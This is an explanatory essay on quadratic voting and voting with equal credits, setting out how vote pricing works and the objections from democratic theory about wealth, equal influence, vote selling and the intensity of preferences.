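# One Person, One Vote and Artificial Currency: Objections from Democratic Theory to Voting with Credits

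## One person, one vote and four ways of pricing votes

One person, one vote is the rule that each citizen casts one vote of equal weight on each decision. Most democracies pair it with majority rule, under which the side with more votes wins, but it also works with other thresholds. A parliament that needs a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution still counts each member once. Since the late 1970s, a few economists have proposed another kind of ballot. Every citizen receives the same budget of credits, an artificial currency that buys only votes, and spends more of it on the decisions he or she cares about most. Some democratic theorists hold that an equal budget preserves the equality that one person, one vote stands for. Others object that credits bring the market into voting, where it does not belong.

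Proposals to price votes start from a gap in majority rule. A ballot records which side a voter is on but not intensity, meaning how much the voter cares. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015) gives the example of a town deciding whether to spend tax money on a park. Ten thousand residents value the park at $100 each, and eleven thousand would rather not have it, but only by $2 each. The park loses by a thousand votes, and the town gives up $1 million in benefits to avoid $22,000 in costs.

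Majority voting can leave every group worse off even when the people who lose on the park win on the swimming pool. Posner and Weyl give the example of a project that benefits groups A and B by 100 each and harms group C by 300. It passes two to one. If the town approves three such projects, and each group takes one turn as C, every group gains 200 and loses 300. A persistent minority, a group that loses most votes year after year, fares even worse because it is in C's position most of the time.

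Both examples measure intensity in dollars, as willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to get the outcome they prefer. Much of the dispute over pricing votes arises because willingness to pay rises with wealth as well as with how much someone cares.

### The currency and the price

A ballot that measures how strongly voters feel can charge them in their own money or in credits from an equal budget, and the price of votes on a single issue can be linear or quadratic. Under a linear price, every vote on an issue costs the same. Under a quadratic price, v votes cost v squared, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The second vote therefore adds 3 to the total and the third adds 5.

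People often confuse the choice of currency with the choice of price, partly because "quadratic voting" now refers to both a version with money and a version with credits. Combining the two currencies with the two prices gives four schemes.

Selling votes for money at a linear price creates a vote market. Strictly, citizens in a vote market sell their votes to one another, but Posner and Weyl consider a simpler version in which the government sells votes on a project at $1 each and anyone may buy any number. Selling votes for money at a quadratic price is money quadratic voting, Weyl's original proposal, in which the government also returns the revenue to all voters in equal shares. If 1,000 residents pay $10,000 in total, each gets $10 back, so someone who spent $9 on three votes gains $1.

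Under linear points, everyone receives the same number of credits and divides them among the issues at one credit per vote. Cumulative voting is a similar, established system in which a voter divides a fixed number of votes among the candidates in one election. Credit quadratic voting also gives everyone equal credits but charges a quadratic price for votes.

Suppose one voter can spend $10,000 on a decision and another can spend $100. Under the credit schemes, each gets 100 credits instead. If both spend everything they have on that decision, the four schemes produce the following results.

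| Scheme | Currency | Price | Richer voter | Poorer voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote market, $1 a vote | Money | Linear | 10,000 votes | 100 votes | 100 to 1 |
| Money quadratic voting | Money | Quadratic | 100 votes | 10 votes | 10 to 1 |
| Linear points, cumulative voting | Equal credits | Linear | 100 votes | 100 votes | 1 to 1 |
| Credit quadratic voting | Equal credits | Quadratic | 10 votes | 10 votes | 1 to 1 |

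The quadratic price shrinks the advantage of wealth, and the equal budget removes it. Under the quadratic price, the ratio between two people's votes is the square root of the ratio between their spending. Posner and Weyl point out that a rich person trying to outvote a thousand poor people, each casting a single $1 vote, would have to spend more than $1 million. At a flat dollar a vote, the same victory would cost a little over $1,000. Very large gaps in wealth still matter, since a fortune a million times bigger buys up to a thousand times the votes.

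These are maximums, and few voters would spend everything on one decision. Even at a ratio of 1 to 1, two voters with equal budgets may have unequal weight on a particular decision. Under credit quadratic voting, someone who puts all 100 credits on one issue casts ten votes there, while someone who spreads them evenly over four issues casts five votes on each, or twenty in all.

### Why the square

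Quadratic pricing reduces the advantage of wealth as a side benefit. Posner and Weyl accept that selling votes at $1 each would give the wealthy too much influence, but their main objection to that price is about incentives and would hold even if everyone were equally rich.

Posner and Weyl imagine Pro, who stands to gain $1,000 from a project, and Con, who stands to lose $50. If each extra vote costs $1 and raises its buyer's chance of winning by one percentage point, a vote is worth $10 in expectation to Pro, who buys a great many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. Adding more Cons changes nothing, because each of them makes the same calculation. Pro wins even when there are more than twenty Cons, who together stand to lose more than Pro stands to gain. In the game-theoretic models that Posner and Weyl cite, buying votes at a fixed price leads to dictatorship by the single person who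 cares most.

Under quadratic pricing, v votes cost v² dollars. The first fraction of a vote costs almost nothing, so even Con buys some, while each addition costs Pro more than the last. If the outcome is worth V dollars to a voter and each vote adds p to the chance of winning, the voter maximizes pVv − v² by buying v = pV/2 votes. With p at one per cent, Pro buys five votes for $25 and Con buys a quarter of a vote for about six cents (the theory allows fractions). Twenty Cons exactly balance Pro. A twenty-first defeats the project, and with that many Cons the group as a whole would be better off without it.

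*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) compares pricing rules in which v votes cost v raised to some power a. At a power of 1.5, someone who cares twice as much as another voter casts four times as many votes; at a power of 3, only about 1.4 times as many. At a power of 2, votes are proportional to how much each voter cares. As the power falls towards 1, the voter who cares most decides the outcome, as in the $1 market. As it rises without limit, everyone ends up buying one vote, which is one person, one vote again. Lalley and Weyl prove that, within their model, the quadratic price is the only one that always picks the side with more at stake in total.

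The proof assumes that all voters have the same estimate of p, the chance that one more vote decides the outcome. This is a fair approximation in a large electorate. Posner and Weyl concede that it can fail in a small group, because a voter with extreme preferences knows that she is an outlier and will estimate the chance of a tie differently from everyone else.

### What changes when voters pay in credits

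Voters can spend leftover money on anything, but they can use leftover credits only on other decisions, so a credit scheme needs several decisions on the ballot or a series of them over time. Lalley and Weyl, whose 2018 version uses "voice credits", assume that voters hold a large stock and face so many later decisions that a saved credit keeps a steady value. That is a strong assumption for a ballot with four questions. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, observed that nobody had yet worked out how strategic voters would behave under credit quadratic voting across several elections. They found that the efficiency result carries over to credits if voters believe each extra vote on an issue improves their odds by the same amount.

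When budgets are already equal, the quadratic price instead serves to stop voters from spending all their credits on one issue. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and two issues to vote on, one of which matters twice as much to her as the other, and she has the same chance of swinging either. At a linear price, every credit does the most good on the bigger issue, so she spends all 100 there and has no say on the other. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) report in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* that ordinary point voting almost always pushes people to concentrate their points this way. At the quadratic price, she does best to spend 80 credits on the bigger issue and 20 on the smaller, which gives her about nine votes and four and a half, in proportion to how much she cares about each.

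Credits convey less information than money. They show how a voter ranks her own concerns and how much more she cares about one than another, but someone who cares passionately about everything and someone mildly interested in everything will fill in the same ballot. Tideman and Plassmann argue that an outcome that is optimal in points would generally be optimal in dollars only if a point were worth the same number of dollars to every citizen, and that no government could know enough to arrange this. What an equal budget equalises between citizens is therefore disputed.

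### Storable votes

Another family of proposals gets some of the same effect without a pricing formula. Under storable votes, a voter may hold back votes on some decisions and cast extra ones on others. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) had the European Union in mind, where majority voting speeds up decisions but a member country may want more weight when a fundamental interest is at stake. Her example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which she imagines meeting every month to decide whether to change interest rates. Each member receives one vote per meeting. A member who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second, and one who abstains at both can cast up to three at the third.

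With two members and two meetings, the best strategy is to cast the vote now if the issue matters more than the average issue (discounting the future a little if one is impatient), and otherwise to save it. Both members then expect to do better than under ordinary voting, because each is more likely to win on the issues they care about more. With more members, Casella found counterexamples to this result, though her analysis suggests that the gains persist if the group is large enough, opinions are not too polarised or the series of meetings is long.

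She also distinguished the idea from vote trading. A member who stores votes acts alone and does not need to find a partner or enforce a promise. When one member casts two votes at a meeting, the other members automatically have more relative weight at the rest of the meetings.

*A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) simplifies storable votes for referendums. Each voter gets one regular vote on each proposal plus a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. Of all these schemes, this one departs least from one person, one vote. On a ballot with four proposals, a voter has five votes and can cast at most two on any one proposal. Under credit quadratic voting, a voter with four credits can also cast two votes on her favourite proposal, but that uses all her credits and leaves her no votes on the other three, whereas the storable-votes voter still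 has a regular vote on each.

### Between money and credits

The quadratic price was originally paid in money. In 1977 the economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a way to settle how much of a public good, such as roads or parks, to provide. Each person asks for a change in the quantity and pays, in essence, the square of that change. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced the money with credits in a Harvard working paper usually dated 1980 (Tideman and Plassmann give 1979), which also dealt with quantities rather than yes-or-no questions. In their procedure, the government proposes a quantity of each good, and every citizen receives the same number of credits. Citizens ask for changes up or down, and the squares of a citizen's changes may not add up to more than his or her credits. The government adds the requests together, revises its proposal and asks again until the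 requests cancel out. A citizen's influence on each good is thus the square root of the credits spent on it.

Casella's *Storable Votes* (2002), a working paper that preceded her article, approached the same problem through committee voting. Then in 2012 Weyl proposed "quadratic vote buying", which applied the square to ordinary yes-or-no votes and had people pay in cash. Some early publicity got the arithmetic slightly wrong. The Dish's blog post *Buying Votes Directly* (2012) quoted the economist Steven Levitt's summary, in which the first vote costs $1, the next $4, the next $9 and the next $16, so that four votes cost $30. Under Weyl's rule four votes cost $16 in total. Levitt's prices climb too steeply for people to buy votes in proportion to how strongly they feel.

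In their 2015 article, Posner and Weyl argue mainly for buying votes with money. Near the end of their reply to the worry about the rich, they offer credits as a fallback for readers who "reject all of these arguments." People would receive equal sums of an artificial currency, buy votes with it at the quadratic price, and perhaps save it from one election to the next. Posner and Weyl expected smaller gains from this than from cash, but still a large improvement on majority rule. By 2018 the fallback had become the main proposal. Lalley and Weyl's model uses voice credits that society has distributed in a way it considers fair, such as equally, and they say that relying on real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal.

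The move from money to credits was not complete. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), which Lalley and Weyl co-wrote, analyses a procedure for choosing among several alternatives in which people pay for influence with their own wealth. Each person pays the rest of the group the square of the intensity they express.

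## The case against letting money buy votes

In Posner and Weyl's example, a town votes down a park and loses $978,000. That figure is the sum of what each resident would pay, counting a dollar from one resident as equal to a dollar from any other. Most critics of buying votes with money begin by denying that the dollars are equal. Some also argue that citizens should not trade votes for money even if everyone had the same amount.

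### A dollar matters less to the rich

A rich person and a poor person can care equally about a decision but offer very different sums to get their way, because the poor person has to give up something closer to a necessity. The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher make this the central point of their 2017 critique of money quadratic voting. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, quotes them on the "systematic divergence between utility and willingness to pay", where utility means a person's well-being.

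In their derivation, u is what the decision is worth to a voter in well-being, and b is what one extra dollar would add to that voter's well-being. The voter is then willing to pay u/b dollars. Substituting u/b for V in the formula pV/2 shows that the voter buys (p/2) × (u/b) votes, so votes are proportional to u/b and not to u. The side with the greater total willingness to pay still wins, but it is sure to be the side that cares more only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody.

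Suppose that one rich voter favours a project and three poor voters oppose it. All four care equally, so u is 1 for each of them. The value of an extra dollar, b, is 1 for a poor voter and 0.2 for the rich one. Then u/b is 1 for each poor voter and 5 for the rich voter, who buys five votes to each poor voter's one and wins 5 to 3. The project does three units of harm and one unit of good, and a majority vote would have stopped it.

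The distortion does not always change the result. Laurence and Sher prove that if rich and poor people hold the same spread of views on an issue, money quadratic voting picks the side with more at stake in well-being, because people within each class buy votes in proportion to how much they care and both classes lean the same way. The rule can pick the wrong side when rich and poor disagree. In the example of three poor voters against one rich voter, the outcome depends on how much the poor care. If each of them cares less than a third as much as the rich voter, majority rule picks the wrong side, since the three outvote someone with more at stake than all of them together. If each cares between a third and five-thirds as much, money quadratic voting picks the wrong side. Above five-thirds, the poor correctly win under either rule. Choosing between the rules on these grounds therefore depends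 on how often rich and poor people take opposite sides, and Laurence and Sher doubt that anyone knows.

Their argument extends beyond taxes and parks. If a large sum of money moved from opponents of gay marriage to its supporters, the supporters could pay more and might win a vote they would have lost the day before, even if nobody's feelings had changed. Posner and Weyl's own showcase example has this weakness. They estimate that quadratic voting with money would have defeated Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, because gay and lesbian voters would have paid about $20,000 each on average to stop it, and the surplus of supporters who carried it only about $6,000 each. At those values, a gay or lesbian voter would buy ten votes for every three bought by one of those supporters. The estimate relies partly on same-sex couples being richer than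 average, and Posner and Weyl concede that the measure might still have passed had the minority been "too small or too poor". They reply that minorities do no better when they wait for sympathetic judges. That may be so, but it is hard to see why a couple's claim to marry should weaken when their income falls.

A steeper price would reduce the influence of wealth, but also that of poor voters who care strongly. Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, prove that in large societies with unequal wealth, the only feature of a vote-buying scheme that affects its results is how steeply the cost rises for the first small purchases. The gentler the rise, the more willingness to pay counts relative to the number of supporters. If v votes cost v cubed, the rich voter in the example buys only about 2.2 votes for each poor voter's one, and loses. But a poor voter who cared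 five times as much as the others would also buy only about 2.2 votes for each of theirs. Changing the formula shifts weight between money and the number of supporters, but no formula distinguishes voters who care more from voters who are richer.

### Equal opportunity for influence

Even if money quadratic voting always picked the side that cared more, Laurence and Sher would still object to it. They hold that major public decisions must be democratically legitimate, which requires consulting citizens and giving them equal opportunity to influence the outcome. The consultation requirement rules out deciding by lottery, which treats everyone equally but gives nobody a say. To illustrate the value of a legitimate procedure, they compare two countries that go to war for equally good reasons, one where the citizens decide and one where an authoritarian government does. Citizens under the authoritarian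 government can complain that nobody consulted them. Citizens of the democratic country have no such complaint, even if they rightly opposed the war.

People can have equal opportunity for influence and still use it unequally. Laurence and Sher use "influence" mainly to mean the effect of a person's own votes, leaving aside the power to persuade others. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes because she cares more, Bob has no complaint, since he could have bought as many at about the same sacrifice. Laurence and Sher therefore think that money quadratic voting gives people of equal wealth equal opportunity for influence.

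The case for money quadratic voting fails when wealth is unequal. In a country where only the rich may vote, the poor have an obvious complaint. They would be in much the same position under money quadratic voting if they were too poor to buy votes. Quadratic pricing never quite excludes them, because a small fraction of a vote costs almost nothing, but Laurence and Sher argue that the defect is a matter of degree and grows with the gap in wealth.

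Majority rule can also fail to provide equal opportunity, since a persistent minority can vote but rarely wins. Laurence and Sher concede this and ask how majority rule and vote buying would look to people choosing a constitution. Majority rule will probably produce persistent minorities, but nobody can say in advance who they will be. If votes are for sale, it is clear from the start that the poor will have less say, and they already have less of most other kinds of power. This argument is strongest for a country without fixed ethnic or religious divisions, because where such divisions exist, people can often predict who will lose under majority rule as well.

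The demand that votes be equal when most other things are not is an example of what the economist James Tobin called "specific egalitarianism" in 1970. Specific egalitarians want equality in particular goods, such as health care and education, whatever the distribution of income. Many economists resist this and would rather give poor people money and let them decide what to buy. Weyl raised this objection with Laurence and Sher in correspondence, asking what, apart from the way public goods are produced, justifies protecting them from purchasing power when private goods are not protected.

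Laurence and Sher answer that they want equal authority over decisions about public goods, not equal shares of the goods themselves. A vote may still give one neighbourhood a better park than another. Equal authority is needed to justify inequality to those who have less. A society can fairly tell someone with a low income that the rules permit unequal incomes because citizens, deciding as equals, judged the gains in freedom and prosperity to be worth it. If the rich had more say in making those rules, that justification would be circular. Tobin's other goods do not have this role. Unequal health care may be unjust, for example, but a society does not use health care to decide whether its inequalities are acceptable.

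In *Political Quality* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund argues that democracies should accept some inequality of political input if this increases input overall, because the quality of decisions matters as well as equality. A defender of vote buying could adopt this idea, since nobody loses the chance to take part and those who care can do more. But Estlund's argument depends on better procedures and outcomes, and in the case of the three poor voters the extra votes produce a worse outcome. Laurence and Sher do not give legitimacy absolute priority either. They compare it to joint ownership. If two people own something together, one of them does not gain the right to decide its use merely by caring about it more, although a large enough benefit might sometimes justify overriding the other.

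### Votes that nobody may sell

Both of these arguments lose their force if everyone is equally rich, but another family of objections does not. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin calls some rights "market-inalienable", meaning that their holders may not sell them. Jeffers gives the examples of parents, who may lose or transfer their parental rights but never sell them, and jurors, who may vote on a defendant's guilt but may not take payment for the vote. Society grants these rights for a purpose that selling them would defeat. On this view, the purpose of the vote is what the political theorist Michael Walzer described as collective self-government, and a citizen who votes for a fee has stopped taking part in it.

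Posner and Weyl reply that shareholders may buy and sell votes, so the ban on vote selling cannot reflect anything intrinsic to voting. They argue that the ban must serve particular institutions, and that a group should permit vote selling if it would make the group better off. Radin's side can accept the example, because investors form a company to make money and a shareholder who sells a vote for money is not abandoning that purpose. The two sides disagree about what elections are for.

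Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, uses a small case to isolate the objection. Three campers, stuck in the wilderness for the summer, can make either fishing rods or bows and arrows, and agree to decide by majority vote. Seller and Upright prefer rods. Buyer prefers bows and pays Seller a small sum to vote for them, so bows win. Even if Seller is the richest of the three and Buyer the poorest, and all had the same chance to buy and sell, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Upright has no duty to go along. The campers disagreed about which tools to make, but Seller's vote expressed a preference for bows plus cash over rods without it, not a view on the tools themselves, and nobody had put the cash to the vote. Buyer treated Seller's opinion as an obstacle he could pay to get around, and together they denied Upright's opinion equal weight.

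The argument relies on readers' reaction to the campsite case, and Lippert-Rasmussen admits that it will not move those who see nothing wrong there. It also applies much more strongly to vote markets than to money quadratic voting, in which nobody pays Seller to switch sides. People spend their own money on the outcome they prefer, and their refund does not depend on how they voted. Yet Posner and Weyl describe the scheme as giving the poor a new asset that they can "sell to the rich". If that description is right, the scheme is open to the philosopher Debra Satz's objection to vote markets, which is that the poor would be far more likely than the rich to part with their political power.

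Selling votes also threatens the secret ballot. Secrecy protects voters from intimidation and makes bribery unreliable, because a politician who pays for a vote cannot check how the voter voted. Maloberti (2019), in *Markets in votes*, argues that a legal market would remove these protections even if the law kept ballots sealed. If citizens could sell their votes as coupons, a politician holding a coupon would know exactly what the money had bought, and a citizen who turned down a good offer would reveal something about her loyalties. Politicians could then safely promise jobs or contracts, at public expense, in return for support they can verify. This could happen even among equals, because it depends on verification. Money quadratic voting avoids the problem only if the government can take payment from each voter while hiding the amount from everyone else.

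### The defence of vote markets

For a long time almost nobody defended buying and selling votes. The philosopher Christopher Freiman does, and he summarised his case in *Vote Markets*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He argues that a sale happens only if buyer and seller both expect to gain, and that the state should let citizens sell their votes because it already lets them vote selfishly or foolishly. A market would also reflect how strongly voters care. If 51 per cent barely prefer one candidate and 49 per cent strongly prefer the other, the 49 per cent could buy the votes they need. Finally, politicians already win support with subsidies for particular districts, and Freiman asks why $1,000 in cash is worse than $1,000 in subsidies.

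Economic models of vote trading raise a serious problem for the argument from intensity. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, modelled people who trade votes with one another before a yes-or-no decision. In the equilibrium they characterise, any trade ends with one person holding enough votes to dictate the result, and the group does worse overall than under simple majority rule. *Democracy Undone. Systematic Minority Advantage in Competitive Vote Markets* extends the analysis to electorates that know how many people stand on each side. Only the most intense voter on each side buys votes, and each tries to buy a majority alone. In a very large electorate the smaller side wins about half the time, whatever its size. So the market helps Freiman's passionate 49 per cent, but it would help a passionate 5 per cent just as much, and only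 the two keenest buyers' strength of feeling affects the result.

In *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor attacks the argument from liberty by rejecting its assumption that every added option makes people freer. He argues that taking some options, including selling a vote, leaves people less able to direct their own lives.

To address inequality, Freiman proposes limiting how much people may spend on votes or how many they may buy, as democracies already limit other political spending. Archer and Wilson (2014) reply in *Against Vote Markets* that limits on buyers do not remove the inequality among sellers. Even if the state gave every citizen the same sum to spend on other people's votes, the poor would have more reason to sell their own, because the proceeds, which they could spend on needs such as rent, would mean more to them.

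Taylor thinks heavier regulation could solve this, although he does not favour vote markets himself. He imagines a society of a hundred people, in which thirty are poor, with $10,000 each, sixty are middle-class, with $500,000 each, and ten are rich, with $100 million each. He sets the price of a vote in proportion to its owner's wealth, at $1, $50 and $10,000, to even out the temptation to sell. Buyers must buy votes in packages that mirror the population, with three poor votes, six middle-class votes and one rich vote, so that they cannot collect only the cheap ones. There must also be at least two competing buyers with equal budgets.

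Archer and co-authors calculated in 2019 that a package would cost $10,303, which is more than everything a poor person owns. A rich person could buy all ten packages for $103,030, or about a thousandth of their wealth. A rich person would also collect $10,000 for selling a vote, while a poor person would collect $1. Further rules could close these gaps, for instance by letting only political parties buy, but each rule removes some of the free exchange that was supposed to be the market's advantage. Equal budgets are the clearest example, since two sides with the same amount of money cannot show by spending it which of them cares more.

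The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a narrower claim, that selling a vote is not wrong in itself if the seller casts it for candidates or policies that he or she has good reason to think will serve the common good. Jeffers compares this to letting bartenders serve drinks only when the drink will clearly benefit the customer. The condition answers the worry about self-government, but it leaves little to sell, because a buyer can pay only for a vote that the seller could already justify casting. Freiman rejects the demand that votes serve the common good. He argues that it would also require the state to bar citizens from voting if they cannot pass an exam in economics and political science, which few democrats would accept. His reply works against anyone who would enforce a duty to vote well, but not against someone who would ban vote sales because of their effects on elections.

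### Posner and Weyl's answers on wealth

Money quadratic voting avoids the dictators that an ordinary vote market produces, and Posner and Weyl think it would treat the poor better than majority rule does. Their first example is open robbery, a law that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest one per cent. No beneficiary would pay more than $49, which buys seven votes. In each hundred people, the fifty poorer ones could each buy half a vote for 25 cents and defeat the law by 25 votes to 7.

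This is correct but incomplete, although under the theory the two sides should tie, since one person with $50 at stake faces fifty people with $1 each. Laurence and Sher reach the same conclusion and call it a deadlock. But a system that is neutral about transfers is also neutral about transfers from rich to poor, and about transfers that are part of other policies. A law that brings the rich $110 and costs the poor $100 passes. With the values of a dollar used earlier, the rich gain 22 units of well-being and the poor lose 100.

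Posner and Weyl expect redistribution to survive in another form. People who do not know whether they will lose their jobs or fall ill should be willing to pay for social insurance, and some of the rich will pay for poor relief out of altruism. Laurence and Sher answer that the insurance argument works fully only when everyone faces the same risks, in which case everyone agrees and any voting rule would work. Once people know whether they were born into poverty, those who were and those who were not want different policies, and the richer group can pay more for its preference. Altruism leaves the poor dependent on what others choose to give.

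Another answer is that the rich must pay for their influence and the money goes to everybody. It does, but the amounts are small. In Posner and Weyl's own illustration, a man who loses $800 from a project spends $16 opposing it and receives $28 as his share of the revenue. He gains $12 from the vote but is still $788 worse off overall. The payments can't grow much in a large electorate, because each vote has so little chance of deciding the outcome that people spend only a tiny part of what is at stake for them.

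Posner and Weyl also consider whether the poor could find the cash to defend themselves. They imagine a bill that would bring $99 million to one person, whose lifetime income is $100 million, and cost 99 other people $1 million each, their entire lifetime income. By their calculation, the beneficiary would buy about 2,200 votes for $5 million, while each opponent would buy 22 for about $500. This answers the question about cash, since $500 is easier to find than $5 million. But the 99 opponents would have 2,178 votes in total, so ruining them would weigh about the same as roughly doubling one very rich person's fortune. The example clearly illustrates Laurence and Sher's complaint.

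The quadratic price does limit how many votes a lone magnate can buy. If Silvio Berlusconi, the media billionaire who became prime minister of Italy, had spent €2.5 billion, about half his fortune, he would have bought 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 per cent of the total in a general election. Posner and Weyl add that the rich are often on both sides of an issue, so their votes cancel out. But when the rich are on the same side, money can decide the vote without a magnate. A town of a thousand well-off residents and three thousand poor ones reproduces the 5 to 3 result even if nobody spends more than a modest sum.

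Weyl offers a more ambitious defence. He argues that if the income tax already strikes the best balance between helping the poor and rewarding work, a dollar does equal good in anyone's hands. It does less for a rich person directly, but the prospect of earning it encourages people to produce wealth, and the tax on that wealth helps the poor. Willingness to pay would then be a fair measure. Laurence and Sher doubt that any country is near that balance. They add that a voting system has to work in bad times as well as good ones, and that a country with an unjust tax system has the greatest need for a fair way to vote on it.

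Posner and Weyl suggest charging people a share of their income instead of a fixed number of dollars. This can work perfectly in the case of the three poor voters. If the rich voter has five times the income, she pays five times the price, buys one vote instead of five, and loses by three to one. Laurence and Sher prove that the vote will always favour the side with more well-being at stake only if the price offsets the value of a dollar to each voter in exactly this way.

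It is hard to know how much a dollar is worth to each voter. A price set as a share of income is exact only if a dollar matters a fifth as much to someone with five times the income. If it matters a twenty-fifth as much, the rich voter again buys five votes and wins. Taxable income can also be a poor measure of wealth, since the retired owner of a large estate may report very little income. Laurence and Sher think that how much one person's gain counts against another's is partly a moral question, and they do not want a contested answer built into the voting rules. They also expect many people to find any means test at the polls offensive, even one that favoured the poor. An equal budget of credits, which they call promising, needs no information about anyone's wealth.

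## The case that an equal budget keeps citizens equal

Laurence and Sher object to quadratic voting with money because voters have unequal wealth. They accept that Ann may buy more votes than Bob when the two are equally rich, and an equal budget of credits gives all voters equal means to buy votes, however unequal their wealth.

### Joint owners

Laurence and Sher's comparison of citizens to joint owners helps explain why they find credits promising. Caring more about a single shared object does not entitle one owner to decide its use, but two people who own several objects together can negotiate a division without weakening either one's claim. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, a piano, a boat and an orchard. One might decide what happens to the house and the piano and leave the boat and the orchard to the other. Both began with an equal claim to everything, and each has used hers where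 it matters most to her. Citizens jointly own the decisions on a ballot, and credits let them reach a similar settlement without meeting to bargain.

Jeffers describes the same kind of exchange between two voters, one who cares a lot about topics A and C and another who cares a lot about B and D. Suppose they disagree on all four topics and each has four credits, with n votes on a topic using n² credits. If each casts one vote per topic, they tie on all four and coin tosses decide the results. If each instead puts two credits on each of her two favourites, she casts about 1.4 votes on each, unopposed, and wins both.

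The analogy is weakest on consent. The sisters agreed to their division, but a citizen cannot refuse the trades that a credit scheme makes possible. A voter who wants an equal say on all four topics can put one credit on each, but she will then cast one vote against two wherever an opponent spends all four credits on one topic. That opponent cannot vote against her on the other three, but she may or may not have accepted that trade. Defenders can reply that majority rule does not require everyone's consent either, and that citizens could adopt the credit scheme by an ordinary vote. Laurence and Sher offer the analogy only briefly, at the end of their article, and do not address this difficulty.

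### Influence for influence

Jeffers gives the fullest argument that credits avoid the two standard objections to vote buying, about equality and about inalienability. His main point is that voters can exchange their influence on one political question only for influence on another. A voter who skips a referendum on a cigarette tax can cast an additional vote on the abolition of cash bail, but she cannot sell her vote on the tax to pay for petrol. The poor therefore have no financial reason to give up their influence, and the rich cannot buy it. Jeffers adds that the poor outnumber the rich, so they should do no worse with credits than with one vote on each issue. He limits the claim to "pure" credit systems. If people could buy extra credits with cash, the equality objection would return.

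The arithmetic supports him. A voter with credits divides a fixed budget among the issues according to how much each one matters to her, so neither her wealth nor the value she places on an extra dollar affects her votes. In the earlier example, a rich voter beat three poor voters by 5 to 3. With credits, if all four give the project the same place among their concerns, they cast equal numbers of votes and the project loses by three to one. Similarly, moving a large sum of money from the opponents of gay marriage to its supporters would not change anyone's budget of credits.

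The inalienability objection holds that selling a vote means giving up self-government. Jeffers answers that a voter with credits does not give it up. She decides where to use her influence, no payment tempts her to stop voting altogether, and she can still cast one vote on every topic. He also thinks that the secret ballot is safe, because without buyers nobody has a lawful reason to check how someone voted.

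Lippert-Rasmussen's campers are a harder test, because his objection does not depend on wealth. With credits, nobody could pay Seller to vote for bows. He would vote for rods, which he prefers, though perhaps with only a few votes because he is saving credits for another decision. Buyer might then get the bows anyway. Upright could still complain that Seller's interest in an unrelated matter had affected the choice of tools, but not that Seller had misreported his view. Upright also had the same credits to spend as the other two. The objection is therefore much weaker against credits, though it still has some force. Jeffers himself goes on to oppose credits for another reason, that they shift weight away from voters with no personal stake in an issue.

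Posner and Weyl also defend unequal votes as a matter of freedom. They quote the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1982 that giving each person one vote guarantees everyone a minimum share in public decisions but also sets "a maximum or ceiling". A citizen who would give up a great deal to stop a war and one who has barely thought about it can each cast only one vote. Posner and Weyl compare this ceiling to a limit on speech, and they doubt that formal equality is much reason to trust a rule. They point out that "separate but equal" was formally equal, while affirmative action treats people differently to make them more equal.

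This argument was made for quadratic voting with money, and only part of it applies to voting with credits. An equal budget raises the limit on votes for any single issue, since a voter with ten credits can cast just over three votes on it. It also adds a limit across the whole ballot, which constrains anyone who cares intensely about many issues.

Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl give a more formal version of the equality defence in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*. They build on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that the fair measure of the resources a person uses is how much those resources matter to others. They propose that people have equal power over public decisions when each can impose the same total loss on everyone else.

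This definition leads to a quadratic price. Suppose a town has chosen the amount of road spending that does the most good overall, and each resident's loss grows with the square of the distance from her preferred amount. A small push up or down from the best overall amount helps some residents about as much as it hurts others, so the town's net loss is tiny. A push twice as large causes four times the loss. With several issues, a person's pushes impose a total loss on the rest of society of q₁δ₁² + q₂δ₂² and so on, where δ is the size of the push on an issue and q is the total weight society gives that issue. Letting everybody impose the same total loss therefore means giving everybody the same budget at a quadratic price.

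The price also has to vary between issues, because moving a decision that matters a lot to other people should cost more. Ordinary credit quadratic voting charges the same for a vote on every issue, so it would need adjustment to satisfy this definition. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a suitable outcome exists when the population is very large and preferences take this quadratic form, but they leave designing a procedure to reach it to later work. Their model also covers quantities, such as the size of a budget, not yes-or-no votes.

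### The problem of intensity

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out what he called the problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a slightly smaller minority strongly prefers another, he thought that probably nobody would want majority rule to settle the matter. The park that Posner and Weyl's town turned down is an example.

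Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples who have finished dinner and must decide whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted and has already had an afternoon of chamber music, and he cares enormously that they stay in and talk. Many people would say that Smith should have his way because it is fairer and because it avoids a quarrel, but these are separate reasons. Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl justified departing from majority rule by the need for stability and gave no ethical argument. They also reject the view that an intense preference should prevail just because it is intense.

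Dahl doubted that any rule could solve the problem. According to notes on *dahl preface to democratic theory* at adambrown.info, he considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and found that neither solved it. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, list his reasons for pessimism: it is hard to observe how strongly other people feel, it is hard to decide when a minority is intense enough to prevail, and the American constitution was written with other aims.

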